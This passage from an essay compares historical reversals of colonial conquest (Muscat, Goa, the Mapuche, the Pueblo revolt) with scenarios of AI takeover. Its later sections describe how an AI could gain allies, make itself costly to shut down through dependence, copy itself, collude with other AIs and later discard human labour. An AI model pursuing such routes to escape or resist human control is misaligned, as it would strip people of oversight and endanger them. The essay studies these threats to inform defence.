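Oman took Muscat without a European ally. The Portuguese had held the port and much of the nearby coast since the early sixteenth century, while rival tribes and families fought over the interior. In 1624 religious leaders elected Nasir b. Murshid as imam, the country's religious and political head. Nicolini's chapter in Al Salimi and Staples (2016), *A Maritime History*, describes how Nasir captured the inland forts one by one and then united the tribes against the Portuguese. An attack on Muscat around 1633 failed, but he took the other main ports over the next decade. His cousin and successor, Sultan b. Sayf, captured Muscat in January 1650.

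The Omanis then built a navy, starting with ships they had captured at Muscat and later adding others from Indian shipyards. Fukuda (1991), in *The Maritime Trade and Imams in the Ya'ariba Period*, explains that they kept fighting because the Portuguese still harassed their merchants. By the early eighteenth century the imams had nearly 30 naval vessels, which carried cargo in peacetime to help cover their cost. Alexander Hamilton, a Scottish captain who traded in the region, reported that in 1715 the largest had 74 guns.

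Omani fleets raided Portuguese settlements in India and East Africa. In March 1696 the Omanis besieged Fort Jesus at Mombasa, which had a garrison of 50 to 70 Portuguese and several hundred local men. A relief expedition arrived that December, but disease soon killed all the Portuguese soldiers. According to Nicolini, this left the defence to a local sheikh, 17 of his relatives, eight African men and 50 African women. More reinforcements came in late 1697. The Omanis took the fort on 13 December 1698, a week before another Portuguese fleet arrived.

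Allen, in *Oman Imperial Age*, calls Oman the major Asian power in the western Indian Ocean. Nicolini calls it the dominant sea power in the Indian Ocean by 1700, but that seems too strong given the size of the Dutch and English fleets.

The Portuguese held Muscat for about 135 years. Omanis knew about guns and ships all that time, but they couldn't pay for a war fleet or use one together until someone had united the country. They took Muscat only 26 years after Nasir's election. *J.C. Sharman, Empires of the Weak*, a review of Sharman's book, quotes his view that military gaps between Europeans and Asians "were usually closed quickly", and Muscat was an exception.

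### Why Goa stayed Portuguese until 1961

Goa had many of the same enemies, yet the Portuguese kept it for 451 years. Rivers and creeks surround the old city, and the districts that Bijapur gave up in 1543 supplied food and put some distance between the city and the frontier. Local soldiers fought for the Portuguese there from the 1520s, as Carvalhal, Murteira and de Jesus point out. Many Goans also became Catholics, and local elites took posts in the government and the Church. These ties resemble those that helped Spain in Mexico, but they can't have been enough, because the Portuguese also had converts and local troops in Ceylon and still lost it.

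Goa's enemies were also often busy elsewhere. The Dutch blockaded the city for years without landing an army to take it. In 1683 the Marathas, a growing Hindu power in western India, invaded and nearly captured it, but withdrew when a Mughal army approached. In 1739 the Marathas conquered most of the Portuguese territory north of Bombay and invaded Goa's outlying districts, and the Portuguese paid them to leave.

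Portugal kept Goa for its last 150 years of rule largely because the strongest power in India was willing to leave it there. By the early nineteenth century that power was Britain, which controlled most of the surrounding country. Britain was Portugal's ally and stationed troops in Goa during the wars with France. It also had less reason to seize Goa because the territory's trade had shrunk. India became independent in 1947 and first tried to negotiate. In December 1961 it sent in about 45,000 soldiers, and the garrison of fewer than 4,000 surrendered within two days.

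### The Mapuche and the horse

Pedro de Valdivia founded Santiago in 1541 and began building towns further south, in Mapuche territory, around 1550. The Incas had failed to conquer the Mapuche, who lived in scattered communities and chose war leaders when they needed them. According to Zapater in *Huincas y Mapuches (1550-1662)*, roads and help from the empires' subjects had made Mexico and Peru easier to conquer. Southern Chile had neither, although some Mapuche groups did fight on the Spanish side.

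Lautaro, one of the first successful Mapuche commanders, had spent his teenage years as Valdivia's servant and looked after his horses. He escaped, and in December 1553 he trapped Valdivia at Tucapel. He sent in one group of warriors after another until the Spaniards and their horses were exhausted. His warriors killed Valdivia and all his men. Lautaro died in battle in 1557, but other leaders kept using ambushes and difficult ground.

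The Mapuche also learned to ride. According to the website Mapuche Nation, which follows the Chilean Jesuit Juan Ignacio Molina, they had several squadrons of cavalry by 1568 and a regular mounted force by 1585. Molina wrote two centuries later, so his exact dates may be wrong.

*Rebel Horsemen of the Americas* (Cambridge University Press, 2009) traces the many horses the Mapuche later acquired to the grasslands east of the Andes, where the animals multiplied. The Pehuenche, a mountain people, traded them back across the passes. The colonists couldn't reach those grasslands and had far fewer horses. This trade probably did more to preserve the Mapuche advantage than to create it, because the first Mapuche squadrons must have relied largely on captured horses and their foals.

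In December 1598, Mapuche horsemen under Pelantaru surprised the camp of Martín García Óñez de Loyola, the governor of Chile, at Curalaba. Óñez de Loyola, who had captured Túpac Amaru in the forests of Vilcabamba in 1572, was travelling between the southern towns with about 50 Spaniards and 300 native auxiliaries. The horsemen killed him and nearly everyone with him. A general rising followed, and by 1604 the Spaniards had lost or abandoned seven towns in the south.

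Spain then paid for a standing army on the Bío Bío river, mostly with silver from Peru, and in 1641 it accepted the river as a frontier. It later recovered some territory further south, starting with Valdivia in 1645. The Mapuche heartland stayed independent until the Chilean army conquered it between 1861 and 1883.

### The Pueblo revolt

The Pueblo peoples of New Mexico lived in several dozen farming towns and spoke several unrelated languages. Juan de Oñate claimed the region for Spain in 1598. Disease, famine and forced labour then reduced the Pueblo population from perhaps 60,000 or more to about 17,000 in 1680. Droughts and Apache raids made the 1670s especially hard, and Spanish officials whipped or hanged religious leaders who kept up the old ceremonies.

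Po'pay, one of the men the Spaniards had whipped, planned a revolt by nearly all the Pueblo towns. Runners carried knotted cords from town to town, and people untied one knot each day to count down to the attack. The Spaniards caught two of the runners, so the rebels struck early, on 10 August 1680. They killed about 400 colonists, including 21 friars, and took horses and weapons. They then besieged Santa Fe and cut off its water. On 21 August the governor led the survivors out, and they retreated about 300 miles south to El Paso.

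The rebels' unity didn't last. Po'pay tried to rule all the towns and soon met opposition. Drought continued, and old quarrels between towns revived. In 1692 Diego de Vargas marched north with about 60 soldiers and 100 native auxiliaries and persuaded many towns to submit without a fight. Luis Tupatu, a leader of the northern Pueblo, negotiated with him.

When Vargas returned with settlers in 1693, he had to fight for Santa Fe, and the town of Pecos helped him. A second rising in 1696 also divided the Pueblo. José Naranjo, who had at first opposed the Spaniards, killed his brother Lucas, a leader of the rising, and sent Lucas's head to Vargas.

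Spain regained most of New Mexico but ruled it more carefully. It didn't bring back the encomienda, and priests tolerated more of the old ceremonies. The Hopi, further west, never came back under Spanish control.

### What the reversals have in common

The table compares these cases with Goa, central Mexico and highland Peru. "Population loss" means loss from epidemics and colonial hardship. The figures for the Americas are rough.

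| Place | Population loss | Surviving native state | Invaders' weapons | Outside ally | Unity | Years until reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hormuz | no collapse | Persia | guns, but no warships | English | strong | 107 |
| Malacca | no collapse | Johor | guns and ships | Dutch | weak until Aceh and Johor stopped fighting | 130 |
| Ceylon | no collapse | Kandy | guns, but few warships | Dutch | strong in Kandy | 61, counting from 1597 |
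| Muscat | no collapse | inland Oman | guns, later warships | none | strong after 1624 | about 135 |
| Mombasa | no collapse | none in the town | guns and Omani warships | Oman | weak | about 105 |
| Southern Chile | perhaps half | no state, but free territory | horses, few guns | Pehuenche traders | temporary alliances | about 50 |
| New Mexico | perhaps 70% or more | no state, but self-governing towns | captured horses and guns | some Apache | strong in 1680, weak by 1692 | 82, then reconquered after 12 |
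| Goa | no collapse | Bijapur, later the Marathas | guns, some warships | rarely | weak | 451 |
| Central Mexico | over 75% | none after 1521 | very few | none | weak | 300, with no native state restored |
| Highland Peru | half or more | Vilcabamba until 1572 | some horses and guns | none | weak | 291, with no native state restored |

Nearly all the successful efforts started from a place the invaders didn't control, where people could train, store weapons and recover from defeats. New Mexico is a partial exception. Its people had submitted to Spain, but fewer than 3,000 colonists lived among them, and people in the towns could still organise a revolt in secret. The winners had also copied, captured or borrowed whatever had given the invaders their advantage, which was horses in southern Chile and warships at the ports.

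Central Mexico met neither condition after 1521. No independent state remained near the capital, and few native people had horses or guns. Highland Peru came closer to meeting them, because Vilcabamba stayed independent until 1572 and its soldiers had some Spanish weapons. But Vilcabamba had no foreign ally, and many Andeans had bad memories of Inca rule. The Mapuche had never ruled the peoples around them, so they did not face that problem.

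The two American reversals also show that a people could lose half or more of its population and still drive the Spaniards out. Depopulation may have made Spanish rule in Mexico and Peru easier, but it didn't guarantee that it would last. Southern Chile and New Mexico also had far fewer Spanish settlers than Mexico and Peru, which probably mattered too.

We can't separate these causes with so few cases. Even treating each of the five conditions as a yes or no gives 32 possible combinations, and the table has only ten rows. Some of the rows are connected, since the same Dutch company took Malacca and Ceylon, and Oman took Muscat and Mombasa. Unity is especially hard to judge, because a winning coalition tends to look more united afterwards than it did at the time. The table also leaves out most of the failed attempts, such as the earlier sieges of Malacca.

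Several of the reversals only replaced one foreign ruler with another. The Dutch kept Malacca and the coast of Ceylon. Hormuz had been its own kingdom before Albuquerque came, but in 1622 it became Persian. At Mombasa, soldiers mutinied against the Omanis in the late 1720s, and the Portuguese returned in 1728. The townspeople drove them out the following year.

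## Whether the precedents carry over to AI

Humans resisting a hostile AI would start from a better position than the Mapuche or the Omanis, who first had to get horses or warships of their own. People already design AI systems and own the machines they run on. But an AI could learn and multiply much faster than any sixteenth-century army.

The conquests are evidence only about whether an AI could take over. Cortés and Pizarro wanted gold and power, so the history of Mexico and Peru has no bearing on whether an AI would want to take over.

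### What would replace horses, allies and hostages

Spanish soldiers were almost unbeatable on open plains and sometimes helpless in gorges. An AI's advantage would probably be just as uneven. It would be largest in work done on computers and smallest in physical work such as carrying, building or guarding things, at least until robots can do those jobs cheaply. In his 2020 talk, Kokotajlo said that an AI takeover would realistically be mostly non-military. If so, how Cortés won allies and how Pizarro used a captured ruler matter more for AI than Spanish steel and cavalry.

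An AI trained on enormous quantities of text would know far more about past conquests than Pizarro did, although only from reading. Kokotajlo thinks superior intelligence could make up for the missing practice. Practice doesn't guarantee success either, since Hernando de Soto, a veteran of Cajamarca, died on a failed expedition in North America. Millions of people already use AI every day, whereas the Mexica had never met a European, but such familiarity isn't much protection. By 1521 the Tlaxcalans had fought beside the Spaniards for nearly two years, and they still misjudged what would happen after the victory.

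Cortés had to fight the Tlaxcalans before they became his allies, and he needed Malintzin to interpret. An AI would have neither problem, because it can already speak its users' languages, and companies and governments voluntarily give it work and information. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people invite AI systems into the processes they use to run their affairs, and can therefore lose some control to AI far less capable than a superintelligence, which would outthink all of humanity.

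A reader of Kokotajlo's post suggested a precedent that fits this better than Cortés does. The English East India Company had traded in Bengal with the rulers' permission for about a century when Robert Clive marched against the ruling nawab in June 1757 with about 3,000 men, most of them Indian. The nawab had perhaps 50,000, but Clive had made a secret deal with one of his commanders, Mir Jafar, whose troops stood aside at the battle of Plassey. The company put Mir Jafar on the throne, and by 1765 it was collecting the province's taxes. No epidemic helped Clive, and his opponents knew guns and horses well. His small force gained control of a large inland state of near-peers, which happens in none of Kokotajlo's own cases. But Plassey is another hand-picked success, and it happened while the Mughal Empire was falling apart.

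Quarrels among people would probably help an AI as much as they helped Cortés and Clive. A company that is slow to hand work over to AI may lose customers to a faster competitor, and a government may fear a rival's automated army. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls one result of this pressure self-reinforcing dependence, in which everyone else needs more AI to keep up with AI-managed operations.

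Human dependence on an AI could also protect it, as hostages protected the Spaniards. Atahualpa's generals held back because an attack might have killed him, and a government might hesitate to shut down an AI that ran its payment system or power grid. The Mexica, whose ruler was also held hostage, responded by choosing a new one. A country could replace an AI in the same way only if it had kept older systems and people who knew how to run them. But an AI would also need people to supply electricity, make chips and repair machines, much as the Spaniards needed Tlaxcalan food and porters. The side that could do without the other for longer would have the stronger position.

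Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. At Cajamarca, Pizarro took the decision-maker hostage, while Inca officials went on gathering information and carrying out orders. Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control without an AI gaining it, because disrupting the loop is enough. Mexican towns lost control in this way in 1520, when smallpox killed their lords before Cortés could choose new ones.

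The obvious equivalent of smallpox is a pandemic that leaves AI unharmed, as Barnett pointed out in 2020. But if the AI still relied on human technicians, a pandemic would kill its own workforce, so it would help the AI much less than smallpox helped Cortés. Other kinds of crisis might also help, and the AI wouldn't have to cause them, just as Cortés hadn't planned an epidemic. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) describes a crisis that nobody planned, the American stock market crash of 6 May 2010. A single large sell order set off automated trading programs, and shares lost almost $1 trillion in value and rebounded in under half an hour.

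### Conquerors that people build

AI developers have more control over what they build than anyone in Mexico had over Cortés, because they can test an AI before they release it, watch what it does and change it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that this ordinary process has already made language models far more controllable. They say this happened between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released the models, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

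The essay, co-written by the Matthew Barnett who argued with Kokotajlo about disease, doesn't mention the conquests or any other historical takeover. It attacks a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, partly for relying on parables and analogies instead of evidence from real AI systems. Kokotajlo's comparison with the conquistadors is also an analogy, so Barnett and his co-authors would presumably want more evidence from him too.

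One of Barnett and colleagues' arguments does bear on the conquests. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans will get only one try at making a superintelligence safe, because an AI is either too weak to kill everyone or strong enough to succeed. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp line. They point to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world either. They argue that AIs will pass through a similar middle stage, when people will be able to notice and correct problems.

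Cortés was at a middle stage in the spring of 1520, when he could beat Narváez but couldn't hold Tenochtitlan against its own people. The Mexica noticed the problem, drove him out and adapted their tactics, but about 13 months later they had been conquered. So most takeovers have a middle stage, but it is useful only if it lasts long enough for the corrections to work. The Microsoft example is also less reassuring than it sounds, because in 1700 the East India Company was a trading firm that could resist local officials in some situations but couldn't have conquered anything important.

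An AI also needs data centres and electricity, which people own and could switch off. The states that the Spaniards conquered had no equivalent way to stop them. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) lists further obstacles that people could put in an AI's way, such as better security at AI companies and biology laboratories, or cheap AI models that continuously check what other AIs write and remember. These differences should make a takeover harder than the conquest of Mexico was, but they depend on the owners knowing that something is wrong and being willing to act. An owner who would lose a fortune by switching a system off might wait for better evidence, and if the same AI were running on many owners' machines, no single owner could stop it.

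An AI would have no Spain to send it reinforcements, but it might not need any, because it can copy itself. Holden Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, argues that even AIs no more capable than humans could defeat us by quickly coming to rival human civilisation in population and resources. This is a serious argument, but it depends on AIs gaining numbers and resources rather than winning with a small advantage. Cortés and Pizarro are interesting because they were so badly outnumbered, and an AI with billions of copies wouldn't be. The conquests are relevant mainly to the period before an AI has that many copies, when people still limit its numbers by controlling most of the chips.

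People today also know about these conquests, whereas the Incas had heard nothing of what happened to the Aztecs. Anyone can read Cortés's letters, and AI researchers publish detailed scenarios of how a takeover might go. Kraus expects that job losses, scams, autonomous weapons and other visible disruptions would alarm the public well before anyone built a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks", a claim that Kraus thinks would need a book of its own. Sixteenth-century events give some support to both views. Moctezuma had good reports of Cortés's victories and still let him into the city, while the Chinese had some warning about the Portuguese and beat them at sea.

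### Aztecs facing guns

Yudkowsky and Soares, who run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use the Aztec comparison in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In a passage quoted in Transformer's *Book Review*, they predict that a superintelligence would attack with technology we hadn't thought possible, and add, "It'd be like the Aztecs facing down guns." According to Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, they also imagine, in the same chapter, someone teaching an ancient blacksmith to build a refrigerator. Kraus quotes another comparison from the book, between a cavalry regiment from 1825 and a modern army.

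Yudkowsky and Soares use the Aztecs to make nearly the opposite point from Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo thinks the Spanish advantage was modest and still enough. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind an AI smarter than all of humanity together. Their online *Resources for Chapter 6* gives the chapter's title as "We'd Lose". Because they assume overwhelming superiority, Cortés's success lends their conclusion little support, and the conclusion wouldn't change if historians proved that a small edge is never enough.

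The comparison is also historically inaccurate. Guns were among the least important Spanish weapons, and Mexica canoemen learned to dodge their fire within months. The cavalry regiment is a better illustration because learning quickly would not save it. The line about the Aztecs is only an illustration, so the mistake does little to weaken the book's argument, but readers could think that the Spanish took Tenochtitlan simply by shooting people who couldn't fight back.

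Kraus doubts that an AI only moderately smarter than people could quickly invent the kind of technology the book describes. He also points out that it would face billions of humans and perhaps billions of other capable AI agents. The conquests matter most for this kind of AI, which would have an edge but not overwhelming superiority. Kraus also found it implausible that the book's fictional AI, Sable, can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, at a time when companies still do no real safety testing. AI did help to prove the hypothesis in November 2026 without seizing power, so skill at mathematics is evidently a poor guide to the ability to do so.

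Chin's historical precedent for a sudden AI takeover is the 1973 coup in Chile. Salvador Allende's coalition raised its share of the vote from 36% in 1970 to 44% in March 1973, but the army overthrew him six months later. Chin concludes that an established system can quickly lose control to a powerful group with different aims, and that this is hard to prevent or reverse. The coup resembles an AI takeover in one way that Cortés's landing doesn't, because the people who carried it out already worked for the government they overthrew. But the Chilean army had most of the country's weapons, so the coup doesn't show whether a group with only a small advantage could take over.

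### A lead of three months

In his original post, Kokotajlo also considers a world full of AIs that humans mostly control, and suggests that one AI might still take over if it were somewhat better than the rest. The gaps between AI developers today give a rough idea of what "somewhat better" might mean.

Some companies let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best of these models, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best proprietary ones. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4–6 months on benchmarks with public questions and 8–10 months on those with private questions.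 Developers can't train a model on private questions, so the longer estimate is probably more accurate. None of these comparisons can include models that companies haven't released.

All of these gaps are much smaller than those of the sixteenth century. The Mexica would have needed decades to breed herds of horses or learn to make steel, whereas an AI developer can match a rival's current model within a year. If an AI took 28 months to complete its conquest, as Cortés did, others would reach its starting level long before it finished. It would have to keep improving at least as fast as they did, or win much sooner.

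A lead measured in months could matter more if progress sped up. The table gives the lead in terms of progress at today's pace, assuming that AI improves three or ten times as fast as it does now and the followers stay the same number of months behind.

| Lead | Progress three times as fast | Progress ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Raschka) | 9 months' worth | 2.5 years' worth |
| 4 months (Epoch AI) | 1 year's worth | 3.3 years' worth |
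| 8–10 months (private benchmarks) | 2–2.5 years' worth | about 7–8 years' worth |

Nobody knows whether the followers would keep up in such a period. They might fall further behind if the leading company used its best models for research and stopped releasing them. Benchmark scores are also a poor measure of power, because two AIs of equal ability are not equally powerful if one runs on a hundred times as many chips.

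Several AIs of nearly equal power would protect people only if some of them took the people's side. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that AIs nobody knows how to steer would make deals with one another and leave humans out. A comment linked in Kokotajlo's post makes a historical version of this argument. European powers fought one another constantly, but they divided much of Africa and Asia among themselves fairly peacefully. A Native American leader who expected the Europeans' own rules of diplomacy to protect his people would have been badly mistaken.

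Shah Abbas did better at Hormuz because he had a strong army and controlled the silk that his English allies wanted to buy. Humans would have similar leverage over competing AIs as long as they controlled electricity and chips. The number of AIs may also overstate the number of factions. Cortés and Narváez had different interests, but a million copies of one model might share the same goals and act as one. In that case, it would be more useful to count separately trained models, of which there are far fewer.

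### How long the window stays open

One of Kokotajlo's critics objected that "conquest" was the wrong word, because most people in the Americas didn't come under real Spanish control for a very long time. Kokotajlo replied that he cares about the "window of opportunity", the period in which the invaded people still have a realistic chance of throwing the invaders out. Once it closes, they have been conquered in his sense, even if the worst harm comes a century later. For AI, he thinks the window closes when unsafe AIs have so much political, social and military power that nobody can remove them. A window of several decades after the first human-level AI would give people a decent amount of time, but a window of one year would help only those who had prepared in advance.

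Kokotajlo imagines someone in the Americas who hears in 1492 about strangers from across the sea. This person would want to know whether there was time to study the strangers, adopt their weapons and unite against them. Kokotajlo believes there wasn't.

Kokotajlo is right about the Mexica on their own, whose chance ended in August 1521. But for at least another 20 years, the peoples of central Mexico together could probably have driven the Spaniards out. The native troops who marched with the viceroy to the Mixtón War in 1541 were strong enough to turn on him but didn't. Kokotajlo admits that he could be wrong if the Spaniards stayed because too few people wanted to expel them, and this seems to be a large part of the explanation in Mexico. People can therefore lose the political ability to resist while they still have the military strength to do so, which makes the loss very hard for them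 to notice.

Something similar happened in Peru. *Structural Divergence of the Inca Imperial Network, 1400–1572 CE* (2026) compares the provinces that Spain legally claimed with those it actually controlled. The two matched almost completely only in 1569, 37 years after Cajamarca, once royal officials, parishes and tribute registers had spread through the country. This slow overall pace is easier to believe than the study's finding that the sharpest change came in 1542, an odd date for a consolidation of power because the New Laws issued that year provoked the settlers' revolt.

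The Spaniards claimed provinces on paper long before they ran them. With AI, the order might be reversed, with governments and companies keeping their legal authority long after AI systems had begun to make the real decisions. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes such a loss of control as a series of small steps, each of which saves time or money and seems sensible when people take it. If control were lost this way, no single event like the capture of Atahualpa at Cajamarca would warn people that they were running out of time to prevent it.

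People also use up part of any window recognising the danger and agreeing on a response. Suppose an AI becomes visibly dangerous in month 6 and unstoppable in month 30. If governments need 18 months to agree on what to do and another 12 to do it, they finish in month 36, six months too late. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI-driven progress would force the world to handle major problems much faster than its institutions were designed to, with no time for slow trial and error. People could save some of that time by agreeing on some responses beforehand, which the Mexica couldn't do because they didn't know that Spain existed.

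### Whether AI rule would last

Spain held Mexico and Peru for three centuries with very few soldiers. Most of the arrangements that made this possible could have counterparts under AI rule.

| What helped Spanish rule to last | Would it help an AI? |
|---|---|
| Native lords kept their posts and collected tribute | Probably. Officials and managers could stay in office and carry out an AI's decisions |
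| Merchants, lords and settlers profited from the empire | Yes, for as long as the AI had a reason to share |
| Native states distrusted one another | Yes. Governments and companies do too |
| The law kept guns and horses from most native people | Perhaps, if the AI controlled weapons and the supply of chips |
| Epidemics killed most of the native population | It might, but an AI that needed workers would also lose by it |
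| Spaniards settled in large numbers | Copies could spread much faster than settlers, but only where there was hardware to run them |

An AI would lack some of Spain's weaknesses. Spain's empire depended on a king whom Napoleon could take prisoner, and on creoles who had developed their own interests over generations in America. The Chilean dictatorship that Chin uses as a precedent lasted only 17 years, and ended after voters rejected General Pinochet in a referendum that his own constitution required. An AI wouldn't grow old or have children with different loyalties, and it could keep backup copies of itself. It might still split if different versions developed different goals, and people might then regain some influence by helping one version against another.

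A more worrying difference is that an AI might not always need human labour. The Crown needed native farmers and miners, so it had a reason to keep them alive, hear their lawsuits and make concessions when they rebelled. An AI that depended on human workers would have a similar reason to compromise, but only until robots could do the work. If the AI then killed everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares predict, the takeover would be irreversible.

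Any survivors would need roughly what the Mapuche and the Omanis had: a place outside the invaders' control and their own supply of the invaders' technology. The software might be easy to get, because anyone can download an open-weight model and nobody can take back every copy. The hardware would be much harder to get, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. A region cut off from those companies would be like the Mexica, who captured a Spanish cannon but had no powder or shot to fire it.

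A safe refuge would be hard to find too. Southern Chile could feed itself and get horses from across the Andes, whereas almost every modern region relies on others for fuel, medicine and spare parts. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns of "irreversible entanglement", in which people can't remove AI from essential infrastructure and markets without risking collapse. Even a population strong enough to defeat the AI might therefore decide not to. Countries that kept the ability to run their power, food supply and armed forces without AI would have a much better chance, but keeping it would make them less efficient, and competition would push them to give it up.

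People without a refuge of their own might turn to a rival AI for help, but they could end up like Johor and Kandy, which got rid of the Portuguese only for the Dutch to replace them.
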